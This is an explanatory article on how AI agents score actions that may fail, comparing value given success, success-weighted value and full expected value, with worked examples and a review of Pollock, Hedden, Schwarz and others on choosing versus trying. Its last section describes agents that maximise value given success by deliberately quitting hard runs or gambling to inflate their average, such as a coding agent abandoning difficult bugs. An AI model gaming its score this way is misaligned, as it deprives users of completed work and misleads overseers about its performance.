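# Scoring an AI agent's actions: value if the action succeeds, or expected value with the risk of failure

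## Three ways to score an action that may fail

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending requests to other programs or moving a robot's arm. Most agents today are built on a large language model. Their actions can fail because, for example, a server is down, a password has expired or a block slips out of the robot's gripper. An agent usually has to rank its possible actions before it knows which ones will work, so it needs a rule for how much to count the risk of failure. One rule ranks each action by what it would be worth if it succeeded. Another ranks it by its expected value, which is the average of the values of success and failure, weighted by their probabilities. The two rules often rank the same action first, but when they don't, the agent's behaviour depends on which rule its designers chose.

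The question is older than language-model agents. In AI planning, the study of how to work out courses of action in advance, Pimentel and Brem's *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2013) contrasted two aims for a planner. Conventional planners searched for the plan with the highest utility (numerical worth), assuming its actions succeed. Pimentel and Brem's planner searched for the plan with the highest expected utility, counting failed execution among the possible results. Philosophers have a related dispute about whether an agent chooses an act or only the attempt at it.

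### Proposing, attempting and observing

Agents work in a loop. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, from the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes how the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until it has completed the task. A tool is any outside function the model can call, from a file search to a bank transfer. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a similar loop in the company's coding agent, where a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

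For scoring purposes, an agent repeats three steps. It proposes candidate actions and chooses one, attempts it, and observes the result. Attempting an action means issuing it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent scores actions in the proposing step, when it can only estimate what an attempt would lead to.

An agent's attempt may be stopped before it takes effect. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to outside programs, and under its rules for tool calls, *Tools* (2026), a person should always be able to refuse a call. What the agent observes after a call may also mislead it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call by four items: the action, the response the agent receives, the state of the world before, and the state after. It calls a tool atomic if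 the tool's response faithfully reports the change between the two states. Many real tools are not atomic, so an action may have failed even when the tool reports success.

### Four kinds of failure

Some actions never start. *AgentRx* (2026) classifies agent failures and includes cases where a safety policy, login page or paywall blocks a plan that would otherwise have worked, and cases where the agent cannot reach the server. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) includes the case of a correct action that the user has no authority to request. An action that never starts leaves the world unchanged, so normally little is lost except time. The agent may even learn something from the failure. For example, the Model Context Protocol has a category of error message for problems that a model can probably fix itself, such as a departure date in the past. The protocol's *Input Validation Errors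 as Tool Execution Errors* records the decision to put invalid inputs in that category so that models could correct their calls and try again.

Other actions stop partway. In one test task that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built, the agent has to create a customer record, set the customer's status to active and send exactly one welcome message. If the process stops after the record is created, somebody has to finish the job or undo it, and the agent has left things worse than it found them. The failure may not show in the response, because a server can return its ordinary success code after applying only some of the changes.

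An action can also run to completion without having its intended effect, as when the agent picks a sensible command and the server executes it, but the result is wrong. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the term silent failure for incorrect, stale or inconsistent results that escape detection. These can do more harm than a crash because the agent then builds on the mistake.

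Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether its action succeeded. A request may time out before the agent learns whether the server acted on it, or the action may work but an immediate check returns old data because the database takes a while to show the change. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore propose a checking procedure with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. A payment either went out or did not, but an agent that doesn't know which and assumes it failed may send it again and pay twice. A score computed before the action has to include that risk in the value of whatever follows the attempt.

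### Expected value and the Markov decision process

An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. This is the average result over many tosses, not the result of any single toss.

An average score doesn't show how much results vary. Pimentel and Brem tested their planner on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks, where most moves worked with probability 0.72. They compared two plans over 10,000 simulated runs. The bolder plan averaged 32.06 points with a standard deviation of 9.67, and the more cautious one averaged 31.50 with a standard deviation of 6.82. A user who wanted to be fairly sure of at least 20 points could reasonably prefer the cautious plan. Designers can account for such a preference by adjusting how much each outcome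 is worth and then averaging as before, as Pimentel and Brem did.

*Decision Processes*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. The model has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state, given the current state and action. Rewards are numbers attached to those transitions, positive for gains and negative for losses or damage. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The model has no separate label for failure, only next states that are better or worse than others.

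One of the textbook's examples is a robot on a ten-by-ten grid. Each attempted move goes the intended way with probability 0.7 and each of the other three ways with probability 0.1, and bumping into the outer wall gives a reward of -1. One square holds a reward of 10, which is worth 9 to a robot one step away because each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. Early in the calculation, when the neighbouring squares have values close to zero, moving towards the prize is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 from the square on its left and about 6.17 from the square on its right, which borders on the wall. The prize and the chance of reaching it are the same from both squares, so the difference comes entirely from what happens when the robot moves the wrong way.

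### The three scores

For a single action, three numbers are enough:

- the success probability, p: the chance that an attempted action goes through as intended;
- the value given success, v: the expected worth of what follows if it does, net of costs;
- the value given failure, f: the expected worth of what follows if the attempt fails, net of costs.

Doing nothing counts as 0, so a negative number means a result worse than leaving things alone. The scores are then:

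value given success = v

success-weighted value = p × v

full expected value = p × v + (1 − p) × f

Execution risk is the chance that an attempt fails and the harm that failure would do. Value given success leaves out both. Success-weighted value includes the chance of failure but not the harm, because it treats a failed attempt as worth zero.

Scoring a failure as zero is sometimes right. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) describes a paint action that works with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the world unchanged. But many failed attempts leave the agent worse off. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), the philosopher John Pollock considered multiplying an action's expected value by the chance of managing to perform it, but rejected the idea for this reason. Someone who fails to shift a boulder with a pry bar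 has still used energy and may have pulled a muscle.

Suppose every attempt reduces value by c, whether or not it works, and success adds b. Then v = b − c and f = −c, so the full expected value is p × b − c. The success-weighted value is p × b − p × c, which subtracts only a fraction p of a loss that is certain. With b = 100, c = 10 and p = 0.05, the full expected value is −5 and the success-weighted value is +4.5. An agent that used the success-weighted value would go ahead with an attempt that loses value on average.

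Some working systems use success-weighted scoring. In *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models*, Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020) present a planner that rates different ways of doing a task by either their probability of success or their efficiency, which is one divided by the cost. A failed action scores 0 on both measures. They point out that a failed action still has a cost, but the score doesn't include it, so low-cost and high-cost failures score the same.

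*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives a reason not to simply maximise p. An agent that maximised its chance of avoiding injury in a car accident would never get into a car or walk along a pavement.

### A coding agent with three options

Suppose a coding agent has to speed up a slow web service. Option A is to rewrite the search code. This would help most, but the new code has only a 0.4 chance of passing the project's automatic tests. If it fails, the tests block the change and nothing is lost. Option B is to reorganise the live database. This would help nearly as much and has a 0.7 chance of working, but if it goes wrong, people have to repair the database while customers wait. Option C is to store the answers to common searches for reuse. The gain is modest, but the change almost always passes the tests, and if it fails,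 they block it and nothing is lost.

| Option | v | p | f | Success-weighted value | Full expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrite the search code | 100 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| B: reorganise the live database | 80 | 0.7 | −60 | 56 | 38 |
| C: store common answers | 50 | 0.95 | 0 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

An agent that ranks actions by value given success chooses A. One that ranks by success-weighted value chooses B, which scores 56. One that ranks by full expected value chooses C, which scores 47.5, against 40 for A and 38 for B. B's expected value is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−60) = 56 − 18 = 38, and subtracting those 18 points moves it from first place to last. Over many such choices, always choosing C would gain on average 7.5 points more per choice than always choosing A, and 9.5 more than always choosing B.

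Success-weighted value also depends, oddly, on where the scale starts. Suppose the current web service is worth 100, and somebody includes that 100 in every outcome. The success-weighted values become 80, 126 and 142.5, and C overtakes B although nothing about the options has changed. The full expected values become 140, 138 and 147.5, each 100 higher than before, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant k to every outcome adds k to every full expected value, but it adds p × k to a success-weighted value, which favours actions that are more likely to succeed.

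Pollock gives an example with the same arithmetic. An agent gets $10 whatever it does. One option brings another $10, but the agent has only a 50% chance of being able to try it. The other brings an extra $1 for certain. If the agent multiplies each total by its probability, it compares $10 with $11 and takes the extra $1. If it multiplies only the extra money, it compares $5 with $1 and takes the gamble, as it should. Scoring inaction as 0 leaves the money the agent would get anyway out of the calculation.

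### When the scores rank actions alike

Value given success is the simplest score because it requires no estimate of p or f. It ranks actions in the same order as full expected value if every action has the same p, above zero, and the same f. The term (1 − p) × f is then the same for every action, and p × v increases with v. For example, if all three of the coding agent's options have p = 0.7 and f = −10, their full expected values are 67, 53 and 32, in the same order as their v. If p = 0 for every action, they all have the same full expected value, f, regardless of v.

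If actions share only p or only f, ranking them by v can give a different order from ranking them by full expected value. In the original example, A and C have the same f, but C has the higher expected value because it is much more likely to succeed. Now let A and B both have p = 0.7, with f = −100 for A and f = 0 for B. Their full expected values are 40 and 56, so B ranks higher despite its lower v. The two rankings can still match when p and f vary, but this isn't guaranteed.

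Success-weighted value ranks actions the same way as full expected value whenever (1 − p) × f is the same for all of them, usually because every failure is worth 0.

The top action in a correct ranking may still not be worth attempting. With p = 0.1 and f = −60 for all three options, A still ranks first, but its full expected value is −44, so the agent would do better to leave the service alone.

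### The break-even probability

An attempt beats doing nothing when p × v + (1 − p) × f is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives f + p × (v − f) > 0. When v is positive and f negative, this means that p must exceed

−f / (v − f)

For option B, the break-even probability is 60 / 140, or about 0.43. If failure would lose as much as success would gain, the agent needs a better than even chance of success. The break-even probability rises to about 0.91 if the loss is ten times the gain, and falls to about 0.09 if the loss is a tenth of the gain. When f is 0, any chance of success is enough.

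*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) applies the same reasoning to a program that must act before it has finished proving a formula. When the program has two actions available, such as fight and flight, the better one depends on whether the probability that the formula is true is above or below the threshold at which both actions have the same expected utility.

The threshold rises when the alternative is better than doing nothing. If the alternative has a full expected value of x, the numerator becomes x − f instead of −f. Option B's success probability of 0.7 is well above the 0.43 it needs to beat inaction, but it would need more than 0.71 to beat A and more than 0.77 to beat C. These thresholds assume a single attempt, and an agent that can try again needs a different calculation.

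Value given success and success-weighted value have no such threshold. Both are positive for every action with a positive v and some chance of working, so an agent that acts when either score is above 0 will attempt every such action, however bad failure would be.

### Deciding what counts as success

These numbers are meaningless until somebody defines "success". Pimentel and Brem use the word informally for the better of two outcomes. With more than two outcomes, someone has to decide which ones count as success. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues do this with a condition on the state of the world after the action, which holds only if all the expected effects are fully and correctly in place. For a task that records an invoice, a new row in the table isn't enough, because the row may hold the wrong amount. An agent cannot work out such a condition from the tool call alone, so an engineer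 has to write one for each task.

Moving the line between success and failure changes p and v, sometimes by a lot. Suppose option B has three possible outcomes. With probability 0.7, the new database structure goes live and works, which is worth 80. With probability 0.2, it goes live but corrupts some of the data, which is worth −85. With probability 0.1, the database rejects the change after some wasted effort, which is worth −10. If success means that the new structure works, the last two outcomes both count as failure, and their average value is (0.2 × (−85) + 0.1 × (−10)) / 0.3 = −60, as in the first table. If success means only that the new structure goes live, the corrupted data is a consequence of a successful action.

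| Meaning of success for option B | p | v | f | Success-weighted value | Full expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new structure works | 0.7 | 80 | −60 | 56 | 38 |
| The new structure goes live | 0.9 | 43.3 | −10 | 39 | 38 |
| The agent issues the command | 1 | 38 | none | 38 | 38 |

Options A and C fail only when the tests block them, so for them "works" and "goes live" are equivalent and their scores don't change. An agent that ranks by success-weighted value would therefore switch from B, which now scores 39, to C, even though only the definition of success has changed.

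Full expected value stays at 38 throughout. It is the sum of probability times worth over all of an action's possible outcomes, which are mutually exclusive and cover every case. The line between success and failure only sorts the terms of that sum into two groups. The success group adds up to p × v and the failure group to (1 − p) × f, so moving a term from one group to the other doesn't change the total.

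In the bottom row of the table, success means only that the agent issued the command, so all uncertainty about the action becomes uncertainty about its consequences. According to Pollock, practical decision analysts routinely reformulate problems this way, replacing the choice to do something with the choice to try to do it. If the agent can always make the attempt, p is then 1 and the three scores are equal.

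## Choosing an act and trying to perform it

Pollock argued that an agent cannot always attempt the act it chooses, so whether it performs the act can depend on something besides p. Other philosophers have disagreed with him, and with each other, about what an agent chooses when it chooses an act.

### A formula that leaves out the bus strike

Pollock starts from the standard formula of decision theory, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty:

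EV(A) = Σ U(O) × PROB(O/A)

Here O is a possible outcome, U(O) is its worth, and PROB(O/A) is the probability of that outcome given that the agent performs action A. The sign Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Under the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest total.

Pollock imagines choosing between going to a movie and staying home with a book. He would enjoy the movie more, but he can only get there by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The strike matters to his choice, but it doesn't lower the expected value of going to the movie, because that value is an average over the cases in which he actually goes, and in all of those the buses are running. The formula therefore gives v and leaves out p. Suppose the movie is worth 10, the book 7 and an evening at the bus stop 0. The formula ranks the movie first, by 10 to 7, although setting out for it is worth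 only 5.

The formula is a good guide only if the agent can perform whatever action it chooses, an assumption that Pollock calls action omnipotence. The classic authors didn't restrict their theory to actions that an agent is sure to be able to perform. One of their examples was taking a bottle of red wine to a dinner party, which a person can fail to do by dropping the bottle.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, makes the same point with a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and crossing would be better than turning back, but she seriously doubts that she can. The probability that she tries and fails, given that she fords the creek, is zero, so the formula multiplies the harm of being swept downstream by zero, however great that harm is.

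### The search for an act that cannot fail

One possible repair is to keep the formula but apply it only to acts that nobody can fail to perform. Pollock considered several candidates and rejected them all.

Limiting the theory to acts simpler than going to a movie wouldn't solve the problem. Philosophers call an act basic if the person doesn't do it by doing something else. Moving your finger is normally basic, but turning on a light isn't, because you do it by pressing a switch. In Pollock's counterexample, you have to choose now between $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes and $100 for wiggling your right one. Your right finger is paralysed, and you don't know whether it will recover by then. The formula favours the right finger because $100 is more than $10, even if that finger is unlikely to recover in time. People also need a theory of choice for larger matters, such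 as whether to make coffee or work in the garden.

Another candidate is the decision itself, since surely you can decide to wiggle your finger even if you don't manage to wiggle it. Pollock had once suggested something similar, but he came to doubt that people can always decide, since an addicted smoker may be unable to make a real decision to stop. His main objection was that a decision can have consequences unrelated to the merits of the act. Deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, while running might not, because by then she might be excited about it. People also decide to go to the grocery store and then get distracted all afternoon. That lowers the value of deciding to go, but Pollock didn't think it had any bearing on whether he should go.

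The remaining option is to evaluate trying to perform the act. Pollock had also once favoured this option, which he found in a passing remark by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It handles the case of the paralysed finger well. Trying to wiggle the left finger is worth $10, and trying to wiggle the right one is worth $100 multiplied by the chance of success, so trying the right finger is better if that chance is above 0.1.

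Sometimes a person can't even try to perform an act. Suppose someone shows you a wooden block, throws it into an incinerator and asks you to paint it red. According to Pollock, nothing you could do would count as trying, because you believe the block has burned. Even if the incinerator was a trick and the block is safe, you can't try to paint it while you still believe it burned, although somebody else could. If the block really has burned but you think it is sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by throwing the switch for the sprayers.

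You may also be unable to try because you have no paint, or because you don't know which block in a pile is the right one. There is always some delay between deciding and acting, and any of this can change in that time, so you can't be certain now that you will be able to try later. Pollock concluded that an act is safe from failure only if the probability of being able to try it and the probability of performing it if you try are both 1. He could find no act that meets both conditions.

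### Costs of trying

If no act is safe from failure, perhaps the score should change instead. Success-weighted value is not an adequate replacement because it leaves out the downsides of failed attempts, as Pollock's pry bar example showed.

The paralysed finger example doesn't reveal this problem because trying to wiggle the finger has no downside. Suppose instead that trying to move the right finger causes pain you would pay $15 to avoid, and that you have a 0.2 chance of success. Succeeding is then worth $85 and failing is worth −$15. The success-weighted value is 0.2 × 85 = $17, which is more than the $10 for the left finger. But the full expected value is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × (−15) = $5, so the left finger is the better choice.

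Pollock therefore replaced the value of performing the act with the expected value of trying to perform it, EV(try-A). EV(try-A) includes the good and bad results of success, weighted by the chance of success, and all the results of the attempt itself. It is the full expected value for an agent that can make the attempt.

### Where to set zero

The score still has to account for the chance that the agent will be unable to try the act. In one of Pollock's examples, a player in a war game is thinking of attacking with an airplane, but the opponent may destroy it before the player can try. The natural suggestion is to multiply EV(try-A) by the probability of being able to try.

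Pollock's $10 example shows why this doesn't quite work. On top of the guaranteed $10, act A brings another $10 if you can try it (a 50% chance), and act B brings $1 for certain.

| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Total if you can try | $20 | $11 |
| Chance of being able to try | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total × chance | $10 | $11 |
| Gain × chance | $5 | $1 |
| Average amount you end up with | $15 | $11 |

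You keep your original $10 even if you can't try A, so choosing A leaves you with $20 half the time and $10 the other half, an average of $15. Multiplying the totals by the chance of success is a mistake because it removes half of the original $10, which was never at risk. The discounted gains differ by $4, as do the average amounts.

The size of the mistake depends on k, the amount of money you would get anyway. Multiplying the totals gives 0.5 × (k + 10) for A and k + 1 for B. A scores higher if k is below $8, the two tie at $8, and B scores higher if k is above $8. But A is worth $4 more than B on average whatever k is.

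Success-weighted value depends on the zero point in the same way, as the coding agent's options showed. Full expected value doesn't, because its probabilities add up to 1. Pollock points out in a footnote that this is why decision theorists have normally been free to choose their zero point, and why they lose that freedom once they start discounting. He set his zero at what would happen if the agent did nothing.

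### Pollock's formula

One more adjustment is necessary, because being able to try something can be good news in itself. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill in a lottery. You can try to turn a $20 bill around in your hand only if you have won, so the expected value of trying is $20. The expected value of doing nothing is a tiny fraction of a cent. Subtracting the second value from the first gives the act a gain of nearly $20, even though turning the bill around achieves nothing.

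Pollock's solution is to compare trying with doing nothing in the same circumstances, that is, given that you are able to try. Someone who has won the lottery and does nothing also has $20, so the gain is zero. His final formula is:

expected-utility(A) = PROB(can-try-A)·[EV(try-A) − EV(nil/can-try-A)]

PROB(can-try-A) is the probability that the agent will be able to try A. EV(try-A) is the expected value of trying, including the chance and consequences of failure. "Nil" means performing none of the available acts, so EV(nil/can-try-A) is the expected value of doing nothing when the agent could have tried A. If the agent has no chance of being able to try A, the score is 0. Pollock uses "expected utility" only for this new score, though in decision theory the term usually means the same as "expected value".

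The formula looks as if Pollock had built it to fit his examples, and he admits that it seems ad hoc. He justifies it by proving that it ranks acts in the same order as the expected values of policies of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing". The proof is short. The expected value of such a policy is

PROB(can-try-A) × EV(try-A) + PROB(cannot-try-A) × EV(nil/cannot-try-A)

The expected value of doing nothing splits in the same way:

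PROB(can-try-A) × EV(nil/can-try-A) + PROB(cannot-try-A) × EV(nil/cannot-try-A)

The last terms are identical because an agent that follows the policy and can't try A does nothing. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Pollock's formula. The value of doing nothing is the same for every act, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. In the $10 example, the policies are worth $15 and $11 and doing nothing is worth $10, so the scores are 5 and 1.

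The formula treats being unable to start an action differently from starting it and then failing. If the coding agent in the earlier example stores common answers for reuse, the full expected value is 47.5. Suppose this requires a storage server that another team may take away before the agent can start, and there is a 0.8 chance that the server will still be there. If losing the server does no harm, an agent that can't start leaves things as they are, which counts as 0. The score is therefore 0.8 × 47.5 = 38, just below the 40 for rewriting the search code. An attempt that starts and then fails may leave things worse, so EV(try-A) has to include its consequences.

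Pollock's policies also assume that an agent that can't try its chosen act does nothing instead. In the $10 example, an agent that finds out in time that A is impossible could do B. The policy "try A if you can, otherwise do B" is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 11 = $15.50, more than either simpler policy. Pollock mentions policies with a fallback in a footnote but doesn't need them for his argument.

### Options as things the agent can make true

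Pollock still scored ordinary acts but changed how they are scored. Most of the other proposals keep the standard formula and change what it applies to. These proposals concern what an agent's options are. The conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026) reports that there is still little philosophical work on that subject.

In *Chapter 4: Decision*, Jeffrey treats an option as a proposition, something that can be true or false, and a choice as a decision to make it true. This approach is very useful because acts, circumstances and outcomes are all propositions, so a single set of probabilities covers how they bear on each other. Jeffrey knew that people can "bungle an attempt" to make a proposition true, and he regarded talk of choosing an act as shorthand for choosing a gamble that makes the act very probable. The shorthand does little harm when success is almost certain, but it isn't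 much help in the bus strike example.

Hedden takes Jeffrey to mean that an agent's options are whatever it is actually able to do, and objects that fording the creek would then be an option for Jane despite her doubts. Schwarz replies in a blog post that this misreads Jeffrey. In a passage Hedden quotes, Jeffrey defines an option as, roughly, something the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. This seems to support Schwarz, since Jane can't be sure of getting across just by wishing it. The difficulty with Jeffrey's definition is that hardly anything meets it.

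Jeffrey also made a bolder proposal, which *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) discusses in detail. He described an expert marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different joint positions, none of which he could describe. Jeffrey suggested representing each choice by the probabilities it gives to the possible results, such as hitting or missing the target. This is attractive because it makes the risk of failure part of the option and doesn't require the marksman to be certain of anything.

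Schwarz objects that the proposal doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. He imagines a robot that can send its motors a command to move left. If the robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that something will block it, its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it then learns that the floor may be slippery, the option might become a 50–50 gamble. The robot has to work out these probabilities from what it knows, so something must link the command to its likely results. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, finds a related gap in Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't represent how an agent identifies its options.

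### Options as decisions

Hedden defends the view, which Pollock rejected, that an agent's options are the decisions it can make now. He argues that a theory of options must meet three requirements: the agent must be able to carry out each of its options, it must believe that it can, and two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

The last requirement exists because a theory of rational choice should give advice that an agent can follow using what it knows. Suppose Jane has a double with the same beliefs and desires, who faces a similar creek but isn't strong enough to cross it. If options depended on actual strength, Jane might be obliged to ford her creek and her double to turn back, although neither could tell which of them she was. Hedden solves this by scoring Jane's decision to ford the creek. Both women can make that decision, and its expected value includes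 the chance of being swept away.

Hedden illustrates the benefits with Professor Procrastinate, an example adapted from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor invites you to write an article for a prestigious volume. Accepting and writing it would be best, declining would be worse, and accepting but never writing it would be worst. You are able to write it, but you believe you would put it off forever. It seems that you should accept and write, and also that you should decline. He says you should decide to decline, because you can't bring about "accept and write" by deciding now.

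Suppose writing the article is worth 100, declining is worth 0 and accepting without writing is worth −50. If there is a 0.2 chance that you would write it after accepting, the expected value of accepting is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20, so declining is better. Ranking by value given success favours accepting, because 100 is more than 0. Hedden denies that his answer lets lazy people off too lightly. You may still deserve criticism for your weak will, or for believing you are weak-willed without good evidence, but declining is the right response to that belief.

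Hedden and Pollock disagree most clearly about the effects of the decision itself. In one of Hedden's examples, you would like to skip church, but you believe God punishes people who decide to stay home and spares those who oversleep. If you think you would most likely miss church by oversleeping, staying home may have a high expected value even though deciding to stay home has a low one. Hedden thinks only the decision matters. He seems to be right about this case, since nobody can choose to oversleep by accident. His reasoning also weakens Pollock's Congress example. Anyone who runs for Congress on purpose must first decide to, so a spouse's anger at the decision is one of the drawbacks of running.

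The main objection to Hedden is that outside forces could interfere with decisions too. In a common thought experiment, a demon watches your brain and strikes you down if you are about to make a certain decision. You and your double could then have the same beliefs and desires but be able to make different decisions, because only one of you has a demon. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone in the demon's power. Schwarz is inclined to agree, but points out that the mere possibility of such cases shows that what an agent can decide depends partly on facts outside its mind.

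### Options as commands

Schwarz also doubts that ordinary descriptions of decisions are precise enough. "I decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish the marksman's actual choice from thousands of others. A description of the exact angles of his joints would, but he wouldn't recognise it. An option has to be specific enough to pick out one act without including anything the agent is unsure of, and Schwarz argues that no ordinary proposition meets both conditions.

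Schwarz's solution is to generalise from the robot. Whenever an agent chooses, it enters an internal state that controls what it does next, like the robot's command to its motors. Schwarz labels each of these states in the agent's system of probabilities, and the label describes neither the command nor its results. The agent learns from experience what tends to happen after it chooses a label, and under what conditions. It might learn that one label leads to a leftward movement 90% of the time, and less often on a slippery floor.

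This answers the question Jeffrey left open, because the probabilities of success and failure come from the agent's own record of what its commands have done. As Schwarz notes, researchers in artificial intelligence already represent options in roughly this way. In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities represent the chances of success and failure.

A label with no meaning arguably isn't a proposition, but Schwarz is happy to give up the word because he only needs something to which the agent can attach a probability. He also thinks that people can keep using ordinary descriptions in practice. "Eat a berry from the bush" will usually do as an option, and when failure is a serious possibility, they can switch to "decide to eat a berry".

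Schwarz raises a harder problem for his view in a footnote. Suppose you think that a demon may be watching and would strike you down before you could finish deciding to turn left. That is surely a reason not to turn left. But the demon strikes only people who haven't completed the decision, so the probability of being struck down, given that you decide to turn left, is zero. The expected value therefore leaves out the danger, just as it left out the bus strike. Pollock's formula leaves it out too, because it treats someone who can't try as having done nothing, and doing nothing wouldn't provoke the demon. Schwarz tentatively suggests limiting decision theory to agents that fully control their decisions, though he finds it more worrying to exclude people who merely suspect that they don't.

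### Whether trying can fail

Pollock's case against trying depends on the claim that you can't try to paint a block that you believe has burned. Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue in *Trying without fail* that people can try to do things they believe are impossible. Someone certain that a brick wall won't fall over can still try to push it over, perhaps to show investors how strong it is. The demonstration would be a fraud if the person were only pretending to try.

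On their account, it often seems that we can't try to do something because we haven't thought of a way to try. If somebody asks you to lift a rock while staying still, you may say that you don't know how to try. If they then ask you to lift it using only your mind, you will probably stare at it, scrunch up your face and imagine it rising. You could have done that the first time, but you hadn't thought of it. Similarly, a person who believes that the block has burned could try to paint it by pointing a paint sprayer at the ashes.

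Holguín and Lederman go further and argue that trying can't fail, because if you try to try to do something, you thereby try to do it. Their best argument is that exceptions are hard to imagine. If someone asked whether you had tried to lift the rock with your mind, it would be very odd to answer, "No, but I did try to try." They also hold that whenever you try, you try to try. Trying would then be a good candidate for an option in decision theory, because an option should be something you are guaranteed to do if you try.

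One objection to Holguín and Lederman is the case of a yoga student whose teacher says not to try to breathe from the diaphragm but to let it happen naturally. The student tries anyway, apparently without trying to try. They reply that the student may be trying to do something and trying not to do it at the same time. Similarly, a darts player might hit the bullseye by trying to hit a point above it.

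Pollock's point about delay is harder to answer. Holguín and Lederman use "try" very broadly, so that buying a plane ticket to Nepal can count as trying to climb Mount Everest. Even in this sense, a person who plans to paint a block tomorrow may forget or never think of a way to begin. Although trying to try always succeeds, the person may neither try nor try to try when the time comes. So the probability of being able to try can still be less than 1 when the agent chooses.

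Which side is right often makes no difference to the score. In the $10 example, Pollock says that there is a 50% chance of being able to try A. Someone who uses "try" more broadly could say that you can always try A but have only a 50% chance of success. If a failed attempt costs nothing, trying is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = $15, and subtracting the $10 you would get anyway leaves $5, as before. But if a failed attempt costs $9 in wasted effort, trying A is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = $10.50. The gain is then only 50 cents, so B is the better choice because it adds a certain $1.

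## What happens when an agent maximises value given success

A single action has a given probability of success, but a longer task involves many choices, which can include failing on purpose. For a whole task, value given success is the average result of the runs that reach the goal. The agent's policy affects which runs those are, so the agent can raise the average by making sure its worst runs fail.

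### Quitting to improve the average

Suppose a task normally costs 10, but in half of all runs the agent hits trouble and finishing costs 100. An agent that finishes every run has a success probability of 1 and a mean cost of 55. An agent that quits when trouble appears succeeds half the time, and its successful runs cost 10 on average. An agent that ranks policies by their average cost over successful runs will therefore quit, because quitting removes the 100-cost runs from the average without reducing the cost of the others.

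Whether quitting is sensible depends on what the goal is worth. The table compares a goal worth 200 with one worth 80, assuming that abandoning a run carries no penalty.

| Worth of the goal | Policy | Success probability | Value given success | Full expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Finish every run | 1 | 145 | 145 |
| 200 | Quit when trouble appears | 0.5 | 190 | 95 |
| 80 | Finish every run | 1 | 25 | 25 |
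| 80 | Quit when trouble appears | 0.5 | 70 | 35 |

Quitting scores 45 points higher on value given success whatever the goal is worth, but it scores higher on full expected value only if the goal is worth less than the 100 needed to finish a troubled run.

The same thing happens whenever some runs take more effort than the average successful run, because dropping them lowers the average. Some of the remaining runs are then above the new average, so the agent drops those too. If three equally likely runs take 10, 20 and 90 units of effort, the average is 40. Dropping the 90 lowers the average to 15, and dropping the 20 lowers it to 10, but the agent then fails two times out of three. A coding agent that followed this rule would abandon a bug as soon as it proved harder than usual.

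### A gamble that raises the average

*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which the best policy is much stranger. The example uses rewards instead of costs, so a higher average is better.

A fair coin toss decides where the agent goes first. On heads it goes to state s₁, where it collects a reward of r (a whole number) and reaches the goal. On tails it goes to state s₂, where it can choose between two actions. Action α leads straight to the goal with no reward. Action β gives a reward of 1, but the agent then has a 50% chance of failing for good. Otherwise it returns to s₂ and can choose again.

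If the agent always chooses α, every run succeeds and the average reward is r/2. If it always chooses β, it fails whenever the coin lands tails, because it never reaches the goal from s₂. Only the runs through s₁ succeed, so the average reward among successful runs doubles to r.

The agent can do better still by gambling n times and then choosing α. It survives n gambles with probability 1/2ⁿ, and by then it has collected n. The average over successful runs is the reward from those runs, weighted by probability, divided by the total probability of success:

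[½ × r + ½ × (1/2ⁿ) × n] / [½ + ½ × (1/2ⁿ)] = r + (n − r)/(2ⁿ + 1)

The average is below r when n is less than r, and above r when n is greater. But 2ⁿ grows much faster than n, so the advantage soon shrinks. The maximum is at n = r + 2. With r = 2, the results are:

| Gambles before choosing α | Success probability | Average reward of successful runs | Success-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
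| 1 | 0.75 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 2.11 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 2.12 | 1.13 |
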